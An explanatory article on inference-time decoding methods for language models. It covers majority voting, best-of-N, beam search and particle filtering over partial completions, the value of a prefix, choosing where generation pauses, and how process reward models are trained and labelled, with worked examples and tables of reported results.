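# Step-by-step decoding for language models: scoring, pruning and resampling partial completions

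## What it means to generate answers in stages

Step-by-step decoding is a family of methods for generating text with a large language model. The system writes several answers to the same prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals to score the unfinished answers, drop some and copy others, until the answers are complete. Researchers use these methods mostly to get more correct answers to mathematical problems and to steer text towards a property such as formality. The model that writes the text, called the generator, keeps the same weights throughout. Any gain comes from using more computation on each question, so papers classify these methods as "inference-time scaling" or "test-time scaling".

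### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model processes the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

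The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so no program can list them all and take the most probable one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. It is fast, but it cannot go back and change a token, even though the most probable token at one position may lead to a poor answer. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers.

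How different they are depends on the temperature, T. The system divides every logit u by T before applying softmax:

p(token i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.87 and the last token's falls to 0.02, while at T = 2 they are 0.51 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

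### Using N finished answers

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to sample N answers independently. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 8, this is 0.83. The system still has to choose one of the eight answers without knowing which are correct.

Majority voting picks the final answer that occurs most often. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for written-out reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, at temperature 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding to 74.4 percent. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the generator assigned to the solution. With a correction for length,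 accuracy was almost the same (74.1 percent), because the generator assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. A separate scorer could therefore be useful for telling them apart.

Voting can succeed even when most of the answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a model is right 30 percent of the time, and the right answer still wins if the wrong ones are spread over many values. The guide also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but this cannot hold for every question. If the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right answer, extra samples make that mistake more likely to win the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or names, so it is harder to use for essays or other open-ended text.

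Best-of-N returns the finished answer that a scorer rates highest, so it doesn't need to match answers with each other. A scorer is any model or rule that gives a number to a text. Weighted voting combines voting with scoring by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 32 answers per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a much smaller model as the scorer. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

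| Method | AIME 2025 (% right) | GPQA (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 68.8 | 65.0 |

Best-of-N lost clearly to plain voting on the competition problems. A larger pool gives a confident but wrong solution more chances to be ranked first. But the ranking of these methods varies. In *FineVerify* (2026), which tested agents that search the web, best-of-N with four attempts per question averaged 65.8 percent with one of two models, against 60.1 for majority voting and 65.6 for weighted voting. In *KARL* (2026), also on a search task, weighted voting beat both of the others. The ranking depends largely on how good the scorer is and whether the generator's wrong answers agree with one another.

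### The staged loop

All of these rules wait for finished answers. A solution that goes wrong in its second line still runs to the end, at full cost, before anything rejects it. Staged methods look earlier. They work on partial completions, also called prefixes: unfinished answers from the first token to the point reached so far. The stretch of text between two pauses is a step, and it may be a single token, a fixed block, a sentence or a paragraph. In outline:

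```
start with N empty answers to the prompt
repeat until all N answers are finished:
    extend:  the generator adds one step to each unfinished answer
    score:   the scorer gives each partial completion a number
    select:  use the numbers to choose which ones continue,
             and in how many copies
return one answer, by top score, by vote or by a random draw
```

Copies of the same partial completion diverge because the generator samples the next step separately for each one. Best-of-N uses the same loop but pauses only once, at the end.

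Methods differ most in the "select" line. Beam search keeps the k partial completions with the highest scores and extends each of them in several ways. Particle filtering, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, chooses which partial completions to keep at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses particle filtering. At every pause, its algorithm converts the N scores into probabilities with a softmax and draws N partial completions with replacement, so a strong one may be copied three times and a weak one dropped.

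### What the scorer should estimate

A score for an unfinished answer needs a meaning, since an unfinished answer is not yet right or wrong. The standard choice is the value, the expected final reward if the generator finishes the text on its own:

V(prefix) = E[ reward of the finished answer | prefix ]

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a prefix is the probability that the generator will reach a right answer from it. If the generator completes the same prefix 100 times and gets 25 right answers, the estimated value is 0.25. The value depends on both the prefix and the generator, so a stronger generator may succeed from a prefix where a weaker one nearly always fails.

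Finishing every prefix 100 times at every pause would take far more computation than the search could save, so in practice a trained model approximates the result. This is a process reward model for reasoning steps, or an attribute classifier for properties such as tone. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train such a model, which is to sample many complete answers, record their rewards, and fit the model to predict the final reward from the prefix alone.

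Value also leads to a precise statement of what a staged method might aim for. Multiply the generator's probability for each complete answer by that answer's reward, then rescale so that the results sum to one. This is the tilted distribution:

π*(answer) = π(answer) × r(answer) / Z

Here π is the generator's own distribution, r is the reward, which must not be negative, and Z is the sum of all the products. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution is what remains of the generator's output after someone deletes every wrong answer. One could sample from it by writing whole answers and throwing away the failures, but for hard questions that may take a very long time. Exact values offer a shorter route. As Rohatgi and colleagues show, a system that draws each next step with probability proportional to

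π(next step | prefix) × V(prefix + next step)

produces complete answers with exactly the tilted probabilities.

### Finding the best answer, or sampling the good ones

An example shows how this differs from looking for the best answer. Suppose the generator starts a solution with either step A or step B. It writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The probability that it then reaches a right answer is 0.25 after A and 0.75 after B.

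Out of 1,000 sampled answers, about 800 begin with A, and 200 of those are right. The other 200 begin with B, and 150 of those are right. Of the 350 right answers, 57 percent begin with A and 43 percent with B, which are the two steps' probabilities under the tilted distribution. The formula gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and dividing each by their sum, 0.35, gives 0.57 and 0.43. A search for the best first step would always choose B, because B leads to a right answer with probability 0.75 and A with probability 0.25.

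If guidance stops after this first step and the generator finishes alone, the search is right 75 percent of the time and the tilted draw 46 percent, compared with 35 percent without guidance. If exact values also guide every later step, and the system can weigh all possible next steps, both procedures always end in a right answer. They still differ in which right answers they return, because the search never returns one that begins with A, even though most of the generator's correct solutions do. This difference doesn't matter for a competition problem with a single numerical answer, but it does when the user wants variety, as in writing test cases for a program, or wants text that meets a constraint and otherwise reads as the generator would normally write.

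Puri and colleagues argue for sampling mainly because real scorers are inexact. Search looks for the highest score as if the scores were correct, while random selection relies on them only partly.

Search can also fail when the values are perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues construct such a case, shown here with answers of 20 binary digits, which the generator picks by fair coin flips. Every answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns the full reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The value of starting with 1 is 1/512, and the value of starting with 0 is 1/1,024, the chance of ten zeros in a row. A beam search that keeps up to 512 candidates discards every text starting with 0 by the tenth digit and ends with a reward of 1/512. The tilted distribution, by contrast, puts a third of its probability on answers with the full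 reward.

Value averages the reward over everything the generator might write next, but a search for the maximum needs the highest reward still reachable. If that highest reward were known for each partial completion, a beam of one candidate would find the top answer. It is much harder to estimate than the average, though, because ordinary samples from the generator seldom include the best continuation. Rohatgi and colleagues add that other cases favour beam search, so neither aim yields the better method in every case.

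There is also no sharp boundary between the two aims. A common variant of the tilted distribution multiplies the generator's probabilities by exp(r/β) instead of r. A large β leaves the generator's distribution almost unchanged, and a β close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the answers with the highest reward.

### Where the parts came from

Beam search is the oldest of these techniques in language processing. Machine translation systems used it one token at a time, keeping the few partial sentences to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no separate scorer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives two to five as a typical number to keep, and notes that sampling has since become more common for open-ended text because its output is more varied.

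Particle filters come from statistics, where they track a hidden quantity through a series of noisy observations. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites statistical work from 1997 and the filters' use in 2002 to estimate a robot's position. By 2023, Lew and colleagues had applied the same procedure to language models, with partial texts in place of possible positions.

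The scorers came from two lines of work in 2021. Yang and Klein's FUDGE trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a desired attribute, and used its predictions to reweight the generator's next-token probabilities. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to score finished solutions to math word problems, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the standard example of best-of-N for reasoning. Over the next two years, Uesato and colleagues, and then Lightman and colleagues, trained models to judge single reasoning steps. At first, researchers used these judgments mostly to train or improve scorers of whole answers. Tree of Thoughts (2023) made the reasoning step the unit of search, and by 2024 several groups, including Snell and colleagues, were running beam search over steps, guided by a process reward model.

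### Terms from the hardware side

On a graphics processor, generation starts with prefill, a pass in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill fills the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In the next phase, decode, the model generates one token at a time. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that prefill is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic, while decode does little arithmetic per token and spends its time reading the model's weights and the KV cache from memory. Serving systems therefore decode many texts together in a batch, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. N partial completions of one prompt are easy to batch this way.

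## Where generation pauses: tokens, blocks and reasoning steps

The length of a step determines how often the scorer can influence the text. With one-token steps, the system can steer the generator at every token. Best-of-N is at the other extreme, with a single pause, and all other staged methods fall between the two.

### What short steps gain and lose

Suppose a system writes eight answers of 1,024 tokens each. If an error is equally likely anywhere in a step, the step length has these effects:

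| Step length (tokens) | Pauses | Scores computed | Average tokens written between an error and the next pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0 |
| 32 | 32 | 256 | about 16 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 | about 128 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 8 | about 512 |

Frequent pauses can save much more than the wasted tokens in the last column. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, illustrate this with a monkey hitting keys at random and a perfect checker. With 26 keys and a check after every letter, the monkey needs 26 tries per letter on average, or 104 keystrokes for a four-letter word. If the checker looks only at groups of four letters, the monkey needs 26⁴ tries, about 457,000. The difference is smaller for a language model, which guesses far better than a monkey, but frequent checks still help because the system doesn't have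 to find a correct beginning again once it has one.

Real scorers aren't perfect, though, and short steps give them less text to judge. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025), which trains a reward model on cut-off answers, notes that longer prefixes usually carry more meaning and are easier to judge. Scores at neighbouring pauses may also be almost the same. When Chen and colleagues tracked the scores of an 8-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM), more than half of the changes over two steps were smaller than 1 percent of the score range.

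### Marking the end of a step

Most systems for mathematical reasoning pause generation at a stop string. This is a double newline, which usually separates the paragraphs of a worked solution. The scorer also needs a signal for where each step ends. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a special marker follows each step, and the process reward model (PRM) computes its score at that marker from the preceding text alone.

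Sentences make shorter steps. *PACR* (2025), a training method, starts a new step at every newline or full stop followed by a space, and merges any fragment of fewer than five tokens with the step before it. Otherwise, the "2." at the start of a numbered line would count as a step. For computer programs, *FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as a step.

A fixed block of tokens doesn't depend on punctuation and works for any kind of text, but it can end in the middle of an equation. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) criticises both line breaks and fixed token counts because the text at such boundaries often contains little information about how the reasoning is going. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found fixed blocks good enough when a PRM does the scoring, since its scores for partial and complete answers were positively correlated.

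### Unequal lengths, finished answers and caps

Fixed blocks keep all unfinished candidates at the same length. With stop strings, one candidate may stop after a heading and wait while another finishes a long derivation, so the scorer compares candidates of different lengths. The difference matters when a system ranks candidates by the sum of their step scores, though it wouldn't if each score were an exact value. *EGSS* (2026), a search method for software-writing agents, therefore divides the sum by the candidate's length raised to a power γ. Setting γ to 0 leaves the sum unchanged, and larger values bring it closer to an average per step.

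Some candidates also finish before others. The algorithm in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) marks finished candidates as inactive and extends only the rest, until every candidate has produced its end-of-text token. The beam search in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also stops extending finished answers.

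Systems set limits because a generator may never finish. Chen and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per step. They ran 12 rounds when they scored after every step, and 6, 4 or 3 rounds when they scored after every second, third or fourth step. Wang and colleagues gave answers that reached the limit unfinished a reward of zero and their own training label, separate from "correct" and "incorrect", so the scorer could learn to recognise text that was likely to reach the limit. Up to half of the answers from their smallest generator did so. Guided search cut the average answer from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

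### Controlled decoding: choosing the best of K blocks

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares token-by-token guidance, block-by-block selection and best-of-N within one framework. Its scorer is a separate model, V, trained to estimate the value of any prefix.

They trained it in two ways. The first follows Yang and Klein's FUDGE and fits V at every prefix to the finished answer's reward r, by minimising

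½ Σ_t (V(prefix_t) − r)²

A single reward is a noisy target, because the same prefix could have led to many other endings. The second method, CD-Q, replaces r with the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later:

target_t = Σ_z π(z | prefix_t) × V(prefix_t + z)

Here z runs over all possible next tokens and π is the generator's distribution. The target is the actual reward only at the end of the answer. CD-Q can learn from texts the generator did not write, but training requires the generator's next-token probabilities.

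The trained scorer can guide single tokens or blocks. For single tokens, the system draws the next token with probability proportional to π(z | prefix) × exp(λV(prefix + z)), where λ sets the strength of the guidance. For blocks, the generator writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest V. It repeats this until the chosen block ends the answer. A user can start reading once the first block is chosen, whereas best-of-K has to complete all K answers first.

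Selecting for reward pulls the text away from what the generator would normally write. Mudgal and colleagues express this as a KL divergence, the average log-ratio between an answer's probability under the guided system and under the generator alone. It is zero if guidance changes nothing. For an answer of L tokens, they use the bound

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) × ⌈L/M⌉

The first factor is the bound for a single best-of-K choice, and the second is the number of blocks. With K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96, so three blocks add at most 2.88. One best-of-50 choice over whole answers has nearly the same bound, 2.93. Choosing among a few candidates per block can therefore shift the output about as much as choosing among many complete answers. Consistent with this, block-by-block selection with K = 6 produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 in the first experiment, where the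 reward was the logarithm of the answer's length.

The results were weaker for rewards that are harder to predict. For helpful and harmless dialogue, block selection clearly improved on the unguided generator and token-by-token guidance helped little, but neither matched best-of-K at equal divergence. This was partly because the scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. Given two finished replies, they picked the one people preferred about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. The generator in these experiments was the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, so the figures describe models from 2023.

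On the same dialogue task, Mudgal and colleagues varied the block length. For a given divergence, responses generated with shorter blocks generally won fewer comparisons against those from the unguided generator. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, arguing that these would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K.

This comparison probably overstates the disadvantage of short blocks, because it used the bound rather than a measured divergence. If the generator gives one token a probability of 0.99, six one-token draws will nearly always be the same, and choosing among them can add no more than about 0.06 to the divergence, but the formula adds 0.96. Longer blocks are rarely identical, so the bound is closer to their actual divergence.

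### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often trying an approach, abandoning it and starting again. Their traces contain many line breaks, but few mark the end of a complete step. To avoid relying on line breaks, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer that can estimate the value at any token, and paused generation after fixed blocks of tokens.

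Among block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens tested on AIME 2024, 4,096 worked best at all three computing budgets, and smaller blocks lowered accuracy. Answers averaged 11,219 tokens, so a block of 4,096 means only about three pauses per answer, which is close to the best-of-N end of the scale.

With a budget of 256 answers per problem and a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, guided search averaged 45.7 percent accuracy on four sets of competition problems. Weighted voting over finished answers, using the same scorer, averaged 43.2 percent, and plain majority voting averaged 39.7 percent. Scoring finished answers therefore accounted for 3.5 points of the 6-point improvement over plain voting, and pausing during generation added the other 2.5. Scoring used less than 1 percent of the computation, so the computation it required was no reason to avoid shorter blocks.

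### Matching the interval to the generator and the problem

Chen and colleagues studied the interval more systematically, using shorter solutions with double newlines between steps. Their method scores the candidates every g steps. It extends each survivor for g − 1 steps without branching, then generates several alternatives for step g. A longer interval therefore reduces both generation and scoring. For 12-step solutions with four survivors and four alternatives each, their cost formula gives 192 generated steps and 192 scores at g = 1, compared with 96 generated steps and 64 scores at g = 3.

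On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the math-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88 percent when its work was checked every three steps (g = 3). Checking after every step took four times the computation and reached 87.5 percent. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best on the same problems with a check after every step. A weaker generator needs pruning more often because it is less likely to write several correct steps in a row.

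The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks to maintain accuracy. But on the AIME problems, which are harder still, longer intervals between checks tended to work better at medium and large budgets for all three generator-scorer pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration may help more on these problems, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there.

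Choosing g separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems, gave 90.1 percent accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 answers per problem. Beam search scored 87.0 percent and best-of-N 87.6, both with about twice the computation. The strongest alternative, which runs several separate beam searches, scored 89.2, about one point lower. The benchmark came with difficulty labels, which a deployed system would have to estimate.

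In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about budgets, that frequent scoring is worthwhile when more computation is available. Their experiment is a poor test of this because the setting with frequent scoring also uses a different scorer, so any difference could come from either change.

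### Rejecting a step before it is complete

A system can also keep long steps but score them before they are complete. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) generate the first τ tokens of a step for each candidate and score these with an ordinary PRM. They complete the step only for the best quarter of the candidates, then branch each of these into four.

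This relies on the early score P predicting the score F of the finished step. Cheshmi and colleagues assume

F = g(P) + noise

where g is any increasing function. If the noise has scale σ and the best candidate's expected early score exceeds every other by at least Δ, the chance of rejecting the best of N candidates is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

For N = 16, this is 0.002 when Δ is six times σ and 0.27 when it is four times σ. When Δ is only twice σ, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

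To choose τ, they treat a score as the sum of independent contributions from each token. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the final score for a step of L tokens is then √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64 percent of the step. They measured a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. By the same formula, 0.78 at 32 tokens corresponds to a full length of about 53 tokens, so the "early" score would already cover more than half the text. Both scores also come from the same PRM. A high correlation shows that the PRM's scores are stable, but they may be too low for a correct approach at both points.

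Accuracy on final answers is therefore the more important test. Cheshmi and colleagues report 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of performance, but their detailed results depend on the generator. These are the figures for SAT-MATH, a set of school-level mathematics questions, with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and τ = 64:

| Generator and number of candidates | % right, scoring full steps | % right, early rejection | Reduction in computation |
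|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1 | 32.6 | 5.5 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9 | 45.7 | 4.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 1.9 times |

Llama lost 4.5 points with four candidates, where only one survives each cut. Qwen gained. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute this to its long, wandering solutions, because early rejection stops the unpromising ones and leaves room for others. They warn that the assumption may fail for tasks such as creative writing or code with backtracking, where a weak start can still lead to a good result.

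### Pausing where the generator is uncertain

Several recent methods let the text itself determine the step length. They compute the entropy of the generator's next-token distribution,

H = −Σ p log p

and pause or branch where it is high. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. At a near-certain token, extra samples would mostly be copies of one another, so there is little to choose between. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) already used next-token uncertainty to end its segments. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also pause at high-entropy positions. There they insert a token suggested by the reward model's gradients and keep the best of several versions of the segment that follows.

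High entropy may reflect a choice between sentence structures rather than a decision about content. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) gives the example of words like "the" and "it", and so also requires a token to be important according to the model's attention weights. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that splitting at every token with entropy above 0.672 made the steps far too short. It tested this rule with a minimum step length of 200, but its own method splits at double newlines.

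Uncertain tokens also tend to occur close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that, in answers generated for training, the four highest-entropy tokens often fell within one narrow stretch, so the branches explored almost the same decision. Forcing the branch points apart helped, and measuring entropy over whole sentences helped more.

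A system can also vary how much compute it uses at each pause. Quamar and colleagues kept the blocks fixed but sampled more candidates for the early ones, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each time. With the same total compute, this did better than an even split, which did better than saving most samples for the end. Sampling more candidates early also beat best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task. EGSS calls its judge only when the agent is uncertain which tool to use, and some particle filters score every block but resample only when a few candidates hold most of the weight. *MAXS* (2026) stops looking ahead once the candidates' scores barely differ, and switches to ordinary decoding.

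## Reward models that score unfinished answers

Pausing generation only helps if something can score the unfinished text. For reasoning problems, this is usually a process reward model (PRM), a language model further trained to give each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1.

### What a PRM reads and returns

A PRM reads the problem and the steps written so far, with a marker after each step. In the design that *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes, the model computes logits for the words "Yes" and "No" at each marker, and a softmax over these two gives the score:

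score = exp(u_Yes) / (exp(u_Yes) + exp(u_No))

Logits of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.88. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use another design for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, replacing the layer that predicts words with two small layers that output a number directly.

Training needs a label y for each marker. The usual loss for a score s is the cross-entropy:

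−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

Over many similar prefixes, this loss is smallest when s equals their average label. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the meaning of the labels, and researchers use two kinds of label.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A step's label can indicate whether the step is correct or how likely the generator is to reach a right answer from there (the value of the prefix). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the first meaning and notes that other papers use the second.

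The two come apart even on small problems. Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, which is 1, and the generator gets this right 40 percent of the time. Here are three possible first steps, with invented but plausible success rates:

| First step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "7^100 is an odd number." | Yes | 0.4 |
| "7 leaves remainder 2, so I need the remainder of 2^100." | Yes | 0.8 |
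| "7 leaves remainder 3, so I need the remainder of 3^100." | No | 0.8 |

The first step is true but useless, so it doesn't change the chance of success. The last step is false, but 3^100 also leaves remainder 1. A perfect measure of correctness would score the first two steps equally, and a perfect measure of value would score the last two equally. Value is the better guide for a search that only needs the right number, but correctness matters more if someone will rely on the reasoning.

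Steps that are reasonable but make hardly any progress are a practical problem. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions as a model wrote them, and each solution continued from a step the labeller had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of such steps. A beam search guided only by correctness could get stuck in the same way.

Ranking by value can also mislead, because a strong prefix can keep a high value for a while after a bad step. Suppose one candidate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 with its latest step, and another rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Ranking by value prefers the first, although its last step made success less likely. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes also counting the change in the probability of success, which is −0.1 for the first candidate and +0.2 for the second. It argues that this helps when the beam has room for only a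 few candidates.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves towards the solution, and everything else is negative. The labellers knew the final answer but had no model solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. After problems with endless neutral steps, the team generated whole solutions in advance and ended each labelling task at the first negative step.

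Stopping at the first error also avoids having to decide whether step 4 is correct when it follows correctly from an error in step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles this case by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is labelled wrong if it contains an error, so every longer prefix of the same answer is wrong too.

People can still disagree about what an error is. *AutoPRM* (2024) takes its definition from Uesato and colleagues, who counted a step as a significant error if it was incorrect or if it made the right solution unreachable without revising that step. This definition mixes correctness with value. *VersaPRM* (2025) keeps a separate "OK" class for steps that are correct but redundant. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives labels from a proof checker, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test of PRMs, counts a missing justification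 as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this.

Human labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a data set with about 800,000 of them, all for problems from one collection of competition mathematics.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with automatic estimates. For each prefix of a solution, a language model writes several complete continuations, called rollouts, and a program compares their final answers with the known answer. If 3 of 8 rollouts are right, the estimated value is 3/8 = 0.375. The trainer can use this value as a soft label or convert it to a hard label. Zhang and colleagues set the hard label to 1 if any rollout is right and 0 if none is, so this prefix gets a 1.

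Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.375, the standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) = 0.17, so another eight could easily produce 2 or 5 right answers. Hard labels are also unreliable on difficult problems. When a correct step leaves the model with a 10 percent chance of success, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9^8 = 0.43, and the step is labeled "wrong". An incorrect step is labeled "correct" when a rollout recovers from the error, or when the error doesn't change the result, as with 3^100 above.

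Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, tried to reduce both mistakes. They used 128 rollouts for the hardest problems and 32 for the easiest, and compared the success rate after a step with the rate before it. A step counts as good if

success rate after the step / success rate before it ≥ 0.8

If the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.375, the ratio is 0.75 and the step counts as bad, although the hard-label rule would accept it. Labeling steps by this ratio raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 73.2 to 75.2. A threshold of 1.0 lowered it to 72.3, perhaps because rollout estimates often drop slightly by chance.

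### Combining rollouts with a judge

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. Their third source was an LLM judge, a general language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) prompted to check the steps. They tested how well each PRM chose among eight finished answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven benchmarks. They also tested each on ProcessBench, where the PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

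| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (% right) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests give opposite rankings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which are more common on harder problems. A PRM that scores such solutions highly does well at picking right answers but badly at finding errors. The table is weaker evidence against rollouts than it may seem, since ProcessBench doesn't measure value. But none of the three PRMs beat plain majority voting, which scored 66.2.

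To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples passed, and a PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger run that began with 3 million samples, hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, though the two had differed little before it. The released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which uses both the filter and hard labels, scored 67.6 percent on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

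Automatic labels still need checking. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests. Human reviewers checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10 percent.

### PRMs that write out their reasoning

The PRMs above produce a score in a single pass. A generative PRM writes an analysis of the step before judging it, so it can use more computation on steps that are hard to judge.

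A language model can score unfinished answers without special training, but not reliably. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some models began solving the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

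Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They used a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to write many step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 that were short enough and agreed with the human label at every step, and trained their model, ThinkPRM, on these checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels. A conventional PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels scored up to 8 points lower on ProcessBench. The smallest ThinkPRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, also guided a beam search on MATH-500 better than its conventional counterpart.

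GenPRM adds code. For each step it writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and reads the output before deciding. The score is the probability of "Yes" after all this, and the system can average it over several independent analyses. These are the ProcessBench results for versions with 7 billion parameters, together with the largest Qwen model for comparison:

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 |
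|---|---|
| Same training data, verdict only | 60.0 |
| GenPRM, one analysis per step | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, eight analyses per step | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. With eight samples, a version trained only to analyse in words scored 78.8, compared with 69.6 for one trained only to write and run code.

The drawback is the length of the analyses. ThinkPRM typically generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, which can be longer than the solution itself, and a staged search needs a check for every candidate at every pause. When Zhao and colleagues compared methods by total tokens on a set of competition problems, majority voting did better at small budgets, and GenPRM overtook it only at large ones.

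### Outcome reward models on prefixes

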